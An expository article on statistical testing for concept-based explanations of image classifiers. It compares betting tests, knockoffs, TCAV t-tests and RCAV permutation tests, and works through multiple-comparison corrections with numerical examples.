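### From stopping times to a ranked list

The bettor's wealth grows quickly when dependence is strong. If the bettor stakes half the wealth each round and every payoff is 0.4, wealth passes 20 after 17 rounds. With payoffs of 0.2, it takes 32 rounds. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by these stopping times, shortest first. They point out that p-values do not measure the size of an effect, so two concepts that are significant at the same level may differ greatly in importance.

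A stopping time measures importance only indirectly, though, because it also depends on how well the scoring function detects the particular form of dependence. In the conditional test, a concept closely related to another on the list will take longer than an equally influential concept that isn't. Teneggi and Sulam acknowledge that they have no statistical guarantees for the stopping times. The order in which the tests stop also doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the output, since the tests look for any kind of dependence.

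With several concepts, a threshold of 20 for each would allow too many false positives. Teneggi and Sulam instead use a threshold that falls as the list of discoveries grows:

wealth needed for discovery number s = (number of concepts) / (α × s)

For 20 concepts at a false discovery rate of 5%, the first discovery needs a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third about 133 and the twentieth 20. The guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, which is useful because they all use the same images and network. But the rule can be cautious. If wealth peaked at 390 for all 20 concepts, the rule would declare no discoveries, because none had reached 400.

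### Experiments with known answers

Teneggi and Sulam first simulated three concepts and an output, with up to 1,000 samples per test and 100 repetitions. In the most relevant case, the first concept influenced the output only through the third, so it was marginally important but not conditionally important. The conditional test kept false positives to the 5% level in this case. When they gave the first concept a direct influence on the output, the test detected stronger influences sooner.

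The results depended heavily on the kernel, the similarity formula that the scoring function uses to compare records. With a linear kernel, the conditional test never rejected the null hypothesis, no matter how strong the influence was. A poor kernel does not cause extra false positives, but a long list of concepts found unimportant may only mean that the test could not detect their effects.

The second experiment used images of coloured digits on a four-by-four grid. Teneggi and Sulam trained a ResNet-18 on 50,000 of these images to count each kind of digit, and it was more than 99% accurate. They then tested which other digits mattered for the predicted number of red threes. They had generated the images so that the number of red threes depended on the product of the numbers of orange threes and green fives. Blue zeros affected only the number of green fives, and blue twos and purple sevens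 were unrelated to red threes.

The global test ranked blue twos and purple sevens last at every sample size. With a suitable kernel, the conditional test correctly treated blue zeros as adding nothing once the other digits were known. Its ranking was less stable, and with only 100 samples it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives. The local test found green fives important in images with one or two orange threes but not in images with none, where the product is zero regardless of how many green fives there are.

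These results show that the tests can recover a known pattern of dependence, but not that the network uses green fives to count red threes. A network that counts this accurately presumably uses the red threes themselves, and green fives test as important because the two counts are correlated in the images. The saliency map that Teneggi and Sulam criticise for highlighting only the red threes is probably a better guide than the tests to what the network uses.

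### Experiments with photographs

For photographs, Teneggi and Sulam used eight vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. These models can turn a concept's name into a vector, so the analyst does not have to collect examples of the concept.

The first collection contains animals with labelled attributes. For each of ten species, the researchers tested the ten attributes that occurred most often and ten that the species lacks, using up to 400 images for the global test and 800 for the conditional one. For comparison, they used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which classifies images from their concept scores alone. They checked each method's ten highest-ranked attributes against the labels and measured how well the rankings from different models agreed, on a scale from −1 to 1. The second collection, Imagenette, has no attribute labels, so they could only compare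 rankings.

| Method | Top ten attributes that the animal has | Agreement between models, animals | Agreement between models, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global test | 65% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Global conditional test | 57% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 53% | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Choosing ten of the 20 attributes at random would give 50% on average, so the percentages are less impressive than they look. A longer version of the paper, *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), reports a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for both tests. The labels are also an imperfect standard, because an attribute that an animal lacks can still matter by lowering the model's output for that animal, and the conditional test should give a low rank to attributes that the animal has but that are redundant given the others. Agreement between models is encouraging, but several models could produce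 the same wrong ranking.

Most attributes, including many that the animals lack, were significant more than 5% of the time, so Teneggi and Sulam used the top ten rather than all the significant ones. The difficulty that Burns and colleagues described therefore seems to persist to some extent with concepts. In a real network, nearly everything may depend slightly on nearly everything else.

The tests have one clear advantage over the bottleneck models. They explain the original classifiers, which were 99.5% accurate on the animals, whereas the bottleneck models were different classifiers that were 95.1% accurate.

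The local test, which was run on photographs of birds, performed best. Its results agreed closely with human labels. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* reports an F1 score (a measure that combines missed concepts and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.93 when the test held one or two other concepts fixed, and 0.88 when it held four fixed. The agreement between models was 0.82. However, the same human labels were used as the amounts of the concepts and as the standard of comparison. The F1 score therefore shows that the test can distinguish attributes labelled as present from those labelled as absent, which is easier than identifying the attributes that drive the output.

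A concept may also matter in one image but not in general. Teneggi and Sulam found that "fishing" was important for recognising an English springer in a photograph of a dog in water, although it may not matter for the class as a whole.

### Comparing each concept with a synthetic copy

A second approach tests all the concepts at once. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) applies a statistical method that gives every variable a synthetic copy, called a knockoff. The copies must have two properties. First, swapping any of the concepts with their copies must leave the joint distribution of concepts and copies unchanged. If the concepts are stripes, grass and sky, for example, the copy of grass must be related to stripes and sky in the same way as the real grass is. Second, the copies must carry no further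 information about the output once the real concepts are known. Generating the copies without using the output ensures this.

The copies act as a control group. The analyst fits one linear model that predicts the output from all the concepts and all the copies, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and calculates a difference for each concept:

W = |weight of the concept| − |weight of its copy|

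If a concept is unimportant, its copy is just as likely to get the larger weight, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. An important concept should beat its copy and have a large positive W. The number of concepts with large negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many unimportant concepts have equally large positive values. For a false discovery rate of q, the method selects every concept whose W is at least t, where t is the smallest positive threshold that satisfies

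(1 + number of concepts with W ≤ −t) / (number of concepts with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Suppose q is 0.1. If 15 concepts have a W of at least 0.2 and one has a W of −0.2 or lower, the ratio is 2/15, or 0.13, which is above q. If 12 concepts have a W of at least 0.3 and none has a W of −0.3 or lower, the ratio is 1/12, or 0.083, so a threshold of 0.3 is acceptable.

Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method selects either at least ten concepts or none at a false discovery rate of 10%. An analyst with eight concepts would get an empty list, however large their effects. Knockoffs therefore suit long lists of concepts, while the betting tests also work for short ones.

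Xu and colleagues trained a network to extract concepts from images and used knockoffs to find which concepts help a linear model predict the class labels, rather than the output of an existing network. They call a concept unimportant if its weight in the best linear prediction is exactly zero.

To check the error rate, they used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes. They learned concepts from the photographs with and without these labels, then generated artificial class labels from a few randomly chosen concepts plus noise, so they knew which concepts were important. Over ten trials, knockoffs kept the average share of false discoveries below the 10% target, both with and without the attribute labels. Power, the share of important concepts that the method finds, rose as the concepts' effects became stronger. An ordinary linear model with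 a penalty, which selects every concept with a nonzero weight, had a share of false discoveries above 10% in most cases.

The results were less useful with real class labels. Knockoffs selected more than 80% of the concepts learned by standard methods, including colour and brightness for a task involving handwritten digit recognition. These selections need not violate the guarantee, because a learned concept such as "colour" may contain a little information about the digit, which would make its weight nonzero. The guarantee limits the share of selected concepts that have no effect, but people usually also want to exclude concepts with trivial effects.

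Xu and colleagues solved this by adding a penalty during training so that the class labels would depend on fewer concepts. With the penalty, the method no longer selected colour and brightness. This works for building a new network but not for explaining an existing one, because retraining would change the network being explained.

### What the error guarantees assume

Both approaches require a model of how the concepts occur together, which in practice the analyst has to estimate from data. The conditional betting test uses it to draw a realistic amount of grass given the amounts of stripes and every other concept, and the knockoff method uses it to make copies that reproduce all the relationships between concepts.

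A poor estimate can cause false positives. Suppose grass adds no information once stripes are known, but the test draws substitute amounts of grass without properly taking stripes into account. Many substituted records will then combine strong stripes with no grass, which is rare in real photographs. If the scoring function learns to recognise these records by that combination, the bettor's wealth will grow and the test will flag grass as important, even though the output did not help to distinguish them.

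Teneggi and Sulam draw substitutes from real images, giving more weight to those whose other concepts are similar. In all their experiments with photographs, they set the weights so that the substitutes came from the equivalent of 2,000 images. They note that a larger number weakens the conditioning on the other concepts and eventually removes it. A smaller number would match the other concepts more closely but leave fewer images to draw from. The 5% limit is exact only if the substitutes come from the right distribution, which Teneggi and Sulam could not check in the experiments with photographs.

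If the concepts jointly follow a normal distribution, knockoffs only need to match their averages, variances and correlations. This assumption was not reasonable when Xu and colleagues trained concepts on human labels, so they trained another network to generate approximate knockoffs.

Any useful test needs assumptions of this kind. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) cites a proof by Shah and Peters for continuous data. If a test keeps false positives below 5% for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, it cannot detect any real dependence more than 5% of the time. A useful test therefore has to rule out some of these distributions in advance, and its limit on false positives is guaranteed only if the data don't come from one of them.

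### Redundant concepts can both be dismissed

If stripes and grass always occurred together, neither would add information once we knew about the other. A conditional test would then detect no effect of either, even if the network relied entirely on stripes. A negative result therefore doesn't show that the network ignores a concept.

The problem begins well before the overlap is perfect. A common measure of conditional importance is how much worse a prediction becomes when one variable is left out. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) gives a formula for this measure in a simple model with two variables:

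importance = b² × (1 − ρ²)

Here b is the variable's coefficient in the model and ρ is the correlation between the two variables. At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the importance remains, and at 0.99 only 2%. The paper proposes setting the variable to a fixed constant instead of leaving it out, so its importance does not shrink as the correlation rises. But this tests a slightly different hypothesis from conditional independence, and a large constant can weaken the control of false discoveries. The substitution may also create combinations that never occur in real data, on which Burns and colleagues warn that networks can behave strangely.

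Another solution is to test redundant concepts as a group. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* does this for the individual units of a network. It arranges the units in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together, and starts by testing the whole layer. If that test is significant, it tests the two main branches, and it continues down each branch until a test fails. The p-value threshold for a group is

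threshold = α × (units in the group) / (units in the layer)

In a layer of 32 units, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.003 for a pair and 0.0016 for a single unit. These thresholds keep the family-wise error rate for the layer at 5% if the individual tests are valid.

In a simulation with DNA sequences, some pairs of units detected patterns whose presence had a correlation of 0.9. Conditional tests of single units needed at least 2,000 sequences to detect these units reliably. The tree found a significant group within almost every pair at all sample sizes, starting at 200 sequences. It could not identify which unit of a pair was responsible, but it did not rule out both. The paper suggests extending the method to directions in activation space, including concept vectors. An analyst could then report that "stripes or grass" matters, and collect photographs that show one without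 the other if the difference is important.

### Dependence is different from sensitivity

Conditional importance can disagree completely with TCAV's sensitivity, because it depends on which outputs and concepts occur together rather than on how the output changes when the activations change. Teneggi and Sulam prove that, even for a linear output, neither zero sensitivity nor independence implies the other.

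For example, suppose a layer has two units whose activations a₁ and a₂ jointly follow a normal distribution, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The logit is a₁ + 2a₂, and the concept vector is (1, 0), so the amount of the concept is a₁. The sensitivity is 1 for every input, which gives the maximum TCAV score. But the covariance between the logit and the concept is 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0. Because the two are jointly normal, they are therefore independent, so the global test should find nothing. Inputs with more of the concept tend to have a lower a₂, which cancels the concept's effect on the logit.

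Now suppose the logit is just a₁ and the concept vector is (0, 1). The sensitivity is zero, but the concept and the logit have a correlation of −0.5, so the global test would find the concept important.

The conditional test gives the expected answer in both cases if the list of concepts includes both units. In the first case, a₁ adds information about the logit once a₂ is known, and in the second, a₂ adds nothing once a₁ is known. More generally, if the logit is an exact weighted sum of the concept amounts and no amount is determined by the others, a concept has conditional importance exactly when its weight is not zero. In the earlier example of overlapping vectors for stripes and zigzags, zigzags had a weight of zero, so they would have no conditional importance despite their TCAV score of 1.

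In practice, a list of concepts rarely includes everything a network uses, so a listed concept can stand in for a missing one. If an analyst tests grass without listing stripes, grass will look important. The DNA simulation included a similar case, with some units that carried information about the measured result but were ignored by the network, and others that the network used but that carried no information of their own. Tests on the units' activations found the informative units whether or not the network used them. Tests on relevance scores, which trace the output back to the units that contributed to it, at first found only units that were both informative and used.

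This separation failed when the patterns detected by some uninformative units often occurred together with patterns detected by informative units that the network ignored. The procedure removed the ignored units before testing because they had no relevance. With 2,000 or more sequences, the uninformative units then tested as significant in their place.

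## What the usual significance test rejects

Studies that use TCAV usually report a simpler p-value for each concept than the betting and knockoff tests provide. Captum's image tutorial, for example, takes a p-value below 0.05 to indicate that a concept is important for the prediction. We need to know whether a single p-value supports that conclusion before we correct for the number of concepts.

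### A t-test on repeated runs

The t-test that Kim and colleagues apply to repeated runs rests on the expectation that a meaningful concept gives consistent TCAV scores when the reference examples change. It is two-sided and compares the average score with 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

The denominator is the standard error of the average. The p-value gets smaller as t gets further from zero. Kim and colleagues use half the usual significance threshold.

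Kim and colleagues found high scores for dots in the zebra class in GoogLeNet's mixed4a layer. They considered these scores spurious, and the test removed them. Among the vectors that passed, stripes were consistently the most important concept. Li shows a similar result in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*. With ten reference sets of 50 images each, stripes and zigzags pass for zebras and dots fail.

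The number of runs determines whether the test can remove a concept with erratic scores. TCAV scores lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation cannot be much above 0.5, and the standard error with 500 runs is at most about 0.022. Any average above roughly 0.55 or below 0.45 will therefore pass, however much the scores vary. An average of 0.8 could fail only with far fewer runs. If dots failed a test with 500 runs, their average must have been close to 0.5, with high scores in some runs and low scores in others.

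### Comparing the scores with those of random vectors

A common variant replaces the fixed value of 0.5 with scores from control vectors. The analyst trains each control vector to separate two sets of random photographs, uses it to score the same zebra images, and tests whether the concept's scores and the control scores have the same average. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) uses this variant, and Li recommends it with at least ten reference sets. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 sets, a significance threshold of 0.01 and Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different variances.

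The controls measure the baseline instead of assuming it. This could matter if, for example, many sensitivities were exactly zero, because the TCAV score counts zeros as negative. Nicolson and colleagues found that the average control score was often very close to 0.5. This is expected, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3, so the scores average about 0.5 over many random pairs. The two versions of the test therefore usually give similar results.

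Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, applied the variant to a network that classifies recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They stated the null hypothesis as a score of 0.5 but compared the concept's scores with those of random concepts, using 50 random sets. Because the scores clearly violated the t-test's assumption of a normal distribution, they used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares ranks.

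Their results show that a rank test does not always reject the null hypothesis. When the network had to recognise movements of the left fist, activity in the right hemisphere's motor and touch areas was significant in all five layers tested. Activity in the primary visual cortex was not significant in any layer, in either hemisphere. However, switching to ranks only removes the assumption of normality, and the test still treats each run as new evidence about the concept.

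Captum's tutorial uses only four random sets, and each control score is 1 minus the score for stripes from the same run, so comparing the two groups counts every run twice. This multiplies t by √2 and also lowers the t needed for significance, because the test treats four runs as eight observations. A result with a p-value of 0.18 when the stripes scores are tested against 0.5 would have a p-value of 0.05 when the two groups are compared.

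### What more runs can show

Suppose a concept has an average score of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs. With 30 runs, t is 0.02/(0.10/√30), or about 1.1, and the p-value is about 0.28. With 500 runs, t is about 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. The concept becomes significant at the 0.05 level after roughly 100 runs, although its average score has not changed.

The analyst chooses the number of runs. The example on the TCAV Python package's PyPI page uses two, while Kim and colleagues typically use 500. A larger sample makes small effects significant in any t-test, but it usually also includes more of the things being studied. Here, only the reference examples change between runs. The striped photographs, zebra images and network stay the same, so more runs cannot remove error from the choice of striped photographs.

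The choice of concept photographs can produce a significant result even when the concept is meaningless. An analyst could pick 50 random photographs, call them a concept, and compare them with a fresh random set of 50 in each run. If the analyst uses difference-of-means vectors and a late layer where every zebra image has the same gradient, each run gives a score of 0 or 1. The score is 1 if the fake concept's photographs have a higher average along the gradient than that run's comparison photographs.

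The fake concept's average is the same in every run, while the reference average changes. If the fake concept's average happens to be higher than 80% of all possible reference averages, about 80% of the runs will score 1, and the average score will approach 0.8. The fake concept is itself a random draw from the same pool, so this percentage is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An average close to 0.5 would be a coincidence. With enough runs, the t-test detects almost any other value:

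| Number of runs | Share of meaningless concepts with a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 36% |
| 30 | 65% |
| 500 | 91% |

This is an extreme case. In earlier layers the gradients differ between images, so a fake concept's average score will usually be closer to 0.5. But the test still makes the same kind of error, and more runs make it worse. Random control vectors do not help if the test only compares averages, because the controls average about 0.5 and the fake concept does not.

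An analyst can at least state which variation the p-value reflects. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) states that its standard errors reflect variation across words, classes, pairs or items, with the images, the typography and the split between training and test data held fixed. A similar note for TCAV would read: "The p-value reflects variation across reference examples, with the concept examples, class images and network held fixed."

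### Shuffling the concept labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, propose a permutation test that does not become easier to pass as the analyst adds repetitions. The test is part of their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), which also changes the score. RCAV moves the activations a finite distance along the concept vector (10 units in the experiments) and measures the change in the predicted probability of the class. The score is the share of class images for which this probability does not fall, minus 0.5, so a neutral concept scores 0.

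To test stripes, the analyst first trains a vector to separate striped pictures from pictures of other concepts, such as dots and zigzags, and calculates its score. The analyst then shuffles the labels, so that the pictures labelled "striped" are a random mixture of textures, trains a new vector on the shuffled labels and calculates a score for it. Repeating this, for example 500 times, shows what scores the same pictures produce when the labels mean nothing. The p-value is

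p = (number of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from 0 as the real score) / (number of shuffled vectors)

If 10 of 500 shuffled vectors have a score at least as far from 0 as the real vector's, p is 0.02. More shuffles give a more precise estimate of this proportion, but the p-value will not keep shrinking as it does in the t-test.

The formula gives zero if no shuffled vector matches the real one, but a finite number of shuffles cannot show that the probability is zero. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a study of how language models represent texts, avoids this by adding one to both numbers in the formula, as Burns and colleagues did. With 200 shuffles, its smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. With 500, it would be about 0.002. That is low enough for testing one concept, but testing many requires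 more shuffles.

Pfau and colleagues say the t-test fails because the shuffled vectors' scores are not normally distributed and the test underestimates their variance. The fake concept above shows how this underestimate can happen. Its average varies widely with the choice of 50 photographs, but the t-test uses only the variation between runs, divided by the square root of the number of runs.

### Textures for sharks and colours for aprons

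To measure false positives, Pfau and colleagues needed concepts that a network does not use. They paired classes with concepts that seemed unrelated, "great white shark" with textures and "apron" with colours, and tested these pairs in five layers of GoogLeNet. They counted every significant result as a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates before and after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter when there are many tests.

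| Method | Colours for aprons, before | Colours for aprons, after | Textures for sharks, before | Textures for sharks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV with permutation test | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| TCAV with t-test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The contrast between 0% and 100% probably comes from a small number of tests. The percentages are consistent with 20 tests for aprons (four colours in five layers) and 15 for sharks (three textures in five layers). If so, RCAV had one false positive for aprons and two for sharks before the correction, or three in 35 tests. A threshold of 0.05 would produce one or two on average. If the tests were independent, three in 35 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 23%. The uncertainty is larger than that because tests in different layers use the same images and so are not independent.

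The 0% after correction adds little evidence, because a stricter threshold should remove nearly all false positives from so few tests if the uncorrected test is roughly valid. The t-test's failure is more convincing, because all 35 results were significant and the test therefore could not separate important concepts from others in this experiment.

The count also depends on whether the network really ignores these concepts, which Pfau and colleagues acknowledge they do not know. Great white sharks have plain skin, so a network could reasonably treat stripes as evidence against "shark". Both tests are two-sided and would count this negative effect as significant. Pfau and colleagues mention untrained networks as an alternative with a known answer, but concept vectors from such networks are often less accurate, so a low error rate there might not carry over to trained networks.

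A low false positive rate is useless if the test misses real effects. To check, Pfau and colleagues repeated two experiments from the TCAV paper. The t-test found every result significant, while the permutation test found only some layers significant. The permutation test therefore does not reject every concept, but this does not show that its results are correct because, as the researchers point out, nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

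The test can miss even large effects in late layers. When the rest of the network is linear, a fixed vector changes the output in the same direction for every image, so every RCAV score is −0.5 or 0.5. The shuffled vectors then always tie with the real one, and the p-value is 1 for every concept. In such layers, the t-test can instead give false positives, as the fake concept showed.

RCAV changes both the score and the test, so Pfau and colleagues also tried other combinations of the two on the shark textures. One test compared the real vector with random directions in activation space instead of vectors trained on shuffled labels. The table shows the uncorrected false positive rates.

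| Test | With RCAV's score | With TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The choice of test makes the biggest difference, but an analyst who replaces only the t-test and keeps the TCAV score should still expect more than a few false positives. Random directions are a weaker control than shuffled labels, probably because vectors trained on real images, even with shuffled labels, still follow the directions in which the network's activations vary.

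### Three null hypotheses

A permutation test at a threshold of 0.05 is guaranteed to produce false positives no more than about 5% of the time only if the labels have no connection to the activations. This is a different hypothesis from the one that the network ignores textures when it recognises sharks, so a rate of 60% does not contradict the guarantee. Descriptions of TCAV are often imprecise about such differences. For example, the documentation for PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* describes the original test as a comparison with vectors trained on random labels, whereas Kim and colleagues describe a t-test against 0.5.

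| Null hypothesis | What rejecting it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The average score is 0.5 | With these concept examples, class images and network, the score tends to one side of 0.5 | Whether other examples of the concept, or even random photographs, would do the same |
| The score is like that of a random vector | The concept's score differs from the average control score or, in a stricter test, is more extreme than most individual control scores | Whether the difference comes from the named concept or from something else the examples share |
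| The concept labels have no connection to the activations | The real labels give a more extreme score than shuffled labels usually do | Whether the network uses the concept |

The third null hypothesis is false for most concepts that people test. If a classifier can recognise new striped pictures from their activations, the labels and activations are connected, whether or not the network uses stripes. The permutation test's 5% limit covers meaningless concepts but not concepts that the network encodes without using, which are the ones an analyst most needs to rule out.

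*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* shuffles the labels and measures how well simple models can predict them from the representations. All five representations reached the smallest possible p-value, which is good evidence that they contain information about the labels. The test cannot show that a network uses this information, because it does not involve any later output.

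*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports an even clearer rejection. It studies features that a second network extracts from a language model's activations, and compares their average strength in two groups of inputs. The largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the group labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. But according to the paper's full title, a feature's label may describe "an activation regime rather than a causal axis", meaning that the feature can be strong in certain texts without controlling what the model writes about them.

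The second null hypothesis comes closest to what Kim and colleagues wanted to guard against, provided that the analyst treats the random concepts exactly like the real one. For 50 striped photographs and 30 runs, the analyst could create 99 fake concepts of 50 random photographs each. Each fake concept would keep its photographs through 30 runs with fresh reference examples, and the analyst would calculate its average score. The p-value would be

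p = (1 + number of fake concepts whose average is at least as far from 0.5 as that of stripes) / 100

Adding runs would make all 100 averages more precise without making a meaningless concept more likely to pass. In the extreme example with identical gradients, stripes would need an average above about 0.975 or below 0.025 to pass, whereas almost any average outside 0.45 to 0.55 passes the t-test with 500 runs. The comparison requires 2,970 extra classifiers per layer, but the analyst can reuse the fake concepts for every real concept with the same number of examples.

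A test like this would still not detect a concept that the network encodes but ignores. Researchers would need to add meaningful concepts known to be irrelevant, for example by training networks on images where those concepts do not help with the task. They could then check how often each significance test rejects. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the experiment with sharks and aprons, let alone extended it in this way. The permutation test has not replaced the older tests. Nicolson and colleagues cite the RCAV paper as one of several that could have benefited from checking for entanglement, but they use a t-test for their own results.

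## Correcting for many concepts, layers and classes

An analyst who tests 20 concepts at five layers for two classes runs 200 tests. If no concept matters, about ten will be significant by chance, even if every test is valid at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be above 99.99%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment that demonstrated this problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional situations. For the 2025 paper, researchers repeated the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting all its weights at random. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, calculated principal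 components of the activations in each layer, and correlated each component with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove these false positives.

A correction cannot repair p-values that are already wrong. In the earlier late-layer example, 91% of the meaningless concepts passed the t-test with 500 runs. The strictest common correction for 200 tests would lower this only to about 84%. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that "no p-value adjustment changes what the test is a test of". The rest of this section assumes that each p-value is valid on its own.

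### Which tests belong to one family

Kim and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction for m = 2 tests, halving their significance threshold to 0.025, but did not explain which two hypotheses they meant. They wrote that this controls the false discovery rate. The correction controls the stricter family-wise error rate, but only across two tests.

Readers of the paper's charts are likely to interpret far more than two results together. The chart for ping-pong balls in GoogLeNet shows four concepts at ten layers, or 40 scores. With a threshold of 0.025 and no real effects, 40 tests produce one false positive on average. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 64%. Correcting for all 40 tests would require a threshold of 0.00125. The eight charts in the paper's appendix cover 166 combinations of concept, layer and class.

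No formula determines which tests belong in the same family. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* groups tests by the claim they support. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study from outside interpretability, does something similar. It puts 42 exploratory tests on three language models into one family, because the family should include every exploratory claim the paper makes. It tests its nine preregistered hypotheses separately, in one family of three for each model.

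In concept testing, the family therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn. If an analyst wants to claim that a network uses texture to recognise zebras, the family contains every texture at every layer tested for zebras, including layers left out of the final chart. If the analyst searches all 200 combinations for anything interesting, the family contains all 200. Dividing them into 100 pairs and correcting each pair separately would still allow about five false positives.

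A family of tests can also be too large for the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose 42 of the 200 results are significant: 40 for zebras, all correct, and two for sharks, both false. Only 4.8% of the discoveries are false, but everything the analyst would report about sharks is wrong. A limit on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list, so the rate in a small part of it can be much higher. Anyone who wants to draw separate conclusions about zebras and sharks should control the rate within each class.

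### Four corrections for the same ten results

Suppose an analyst tests ten concepts at one layer for one class and gets these p-values: 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. Without a correction, six are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/10 = 0.005. Two concepts pass. The method works because the probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the false-positive probabilities of the individual tests, which is at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05.

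Holm's method gives the same guarantee but relaxes the threshold after each p-value that passes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8, and stops at the first failure. Here the third p-value, 0.012, is above 0.00625, so again two concepts pass. If it had been 0.006, the third concept would have passed under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni. Holm's method never accepts fewer results than Bonferroni, so the only reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity.

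The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It compares the p-value of rank i among m tests with

threshold for rank i = (i / m) × 0.05

It then finds the last rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and counts as significant that result and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, the fifth p-value, 0.024, is just below its threshold of 0.025, and all later ones are above theirs, so five concepts are significant. A result can be significant even if its p-value is above its own threshold. For example, if the second p-value had been 0.011 instead of 0.004, that result would still be significant because the fifth p-value is below its threshold.

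The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works the same way but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. This sum is 2.93 for ten tests and 5.88 for 200. Only the first concept passes under this procedure.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0017 |
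| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.0100 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.0150 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.0200 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.0102 |
| Significant concepts | 6 uncorrected | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. A company announcing that its hiring network uses race in only one layer needs that one result to be right, so it should control the family-wise error rate. An analyst listing concepts to check with edited photographs can accept a few false leads, so the false discovery rate suits that purpose better. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) separates associations that remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction from weaker ones, which it presents only as possible patterns.

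Missing a real effect can also cause problems. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) tested which groups of neurons influence which others in small networks. The method considers a larger group only after all its smaller parts have passed, and it applies a Bonferroni correction for each group size. The correction occasionally removed a link between two neurons, which greatly reduced the number of larger groups the method could find.

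One weakness of controlling the false discovery rate is that adding easy tests can make another concept significant, which cannot happen with Bonferroni. Suppose the analyst adds 15 concepts with obvious effects and p-values close to zero. The p-value of 0.041 now has rank 21 of 25, so its threshold is 0.042 and it becomes significant, although nothing about that concept has changed. The Bonferroni threshold would fall to 0.002. Analysts should therefore leave out known effects, such as red for fire engines, when they apply Benjamini–Hochberg.

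### Tests that share images and examples

The 200 tests are not independent. All the tests for one class use the same images, and a network's activations in one layer determine those in the next. Concepts often share reference examples, and their vectors may overlap.

We can calculate the effect of shared reference examples for difference-of-means vectors. The sensitivities to stripes and dots both subtract the gradient's dot product with the same average reference activations, so an unusual draw of reference examples moves them in the same direction. If the activations vary equally within all the groups, the correlation between the two errors is

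correlation = concept examples / (concept examples + reference examples)

With 50 of each, the correlation is 0.5, even if stripes and dots have nothing else in common. With 500 reference examples, it falls to 0.09.

Dependence between tests does not change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them occur together. In an extreme case, a concept's results at all five layers always agree, so the 200 tests are 40 tests, each reported five times. If no concept has an effect, we should still expect ten false positives, but they come in groups of five, and the probability of at least one is 87%. Each would look like a finding confirmed at four other layers.

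The guarantees of Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli hold however the tests depend on one another, but these corrections can be too strict. In the extreme case just described, a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/40 would be enough, while an analyst who counts 200 tests would use 0.05/200.

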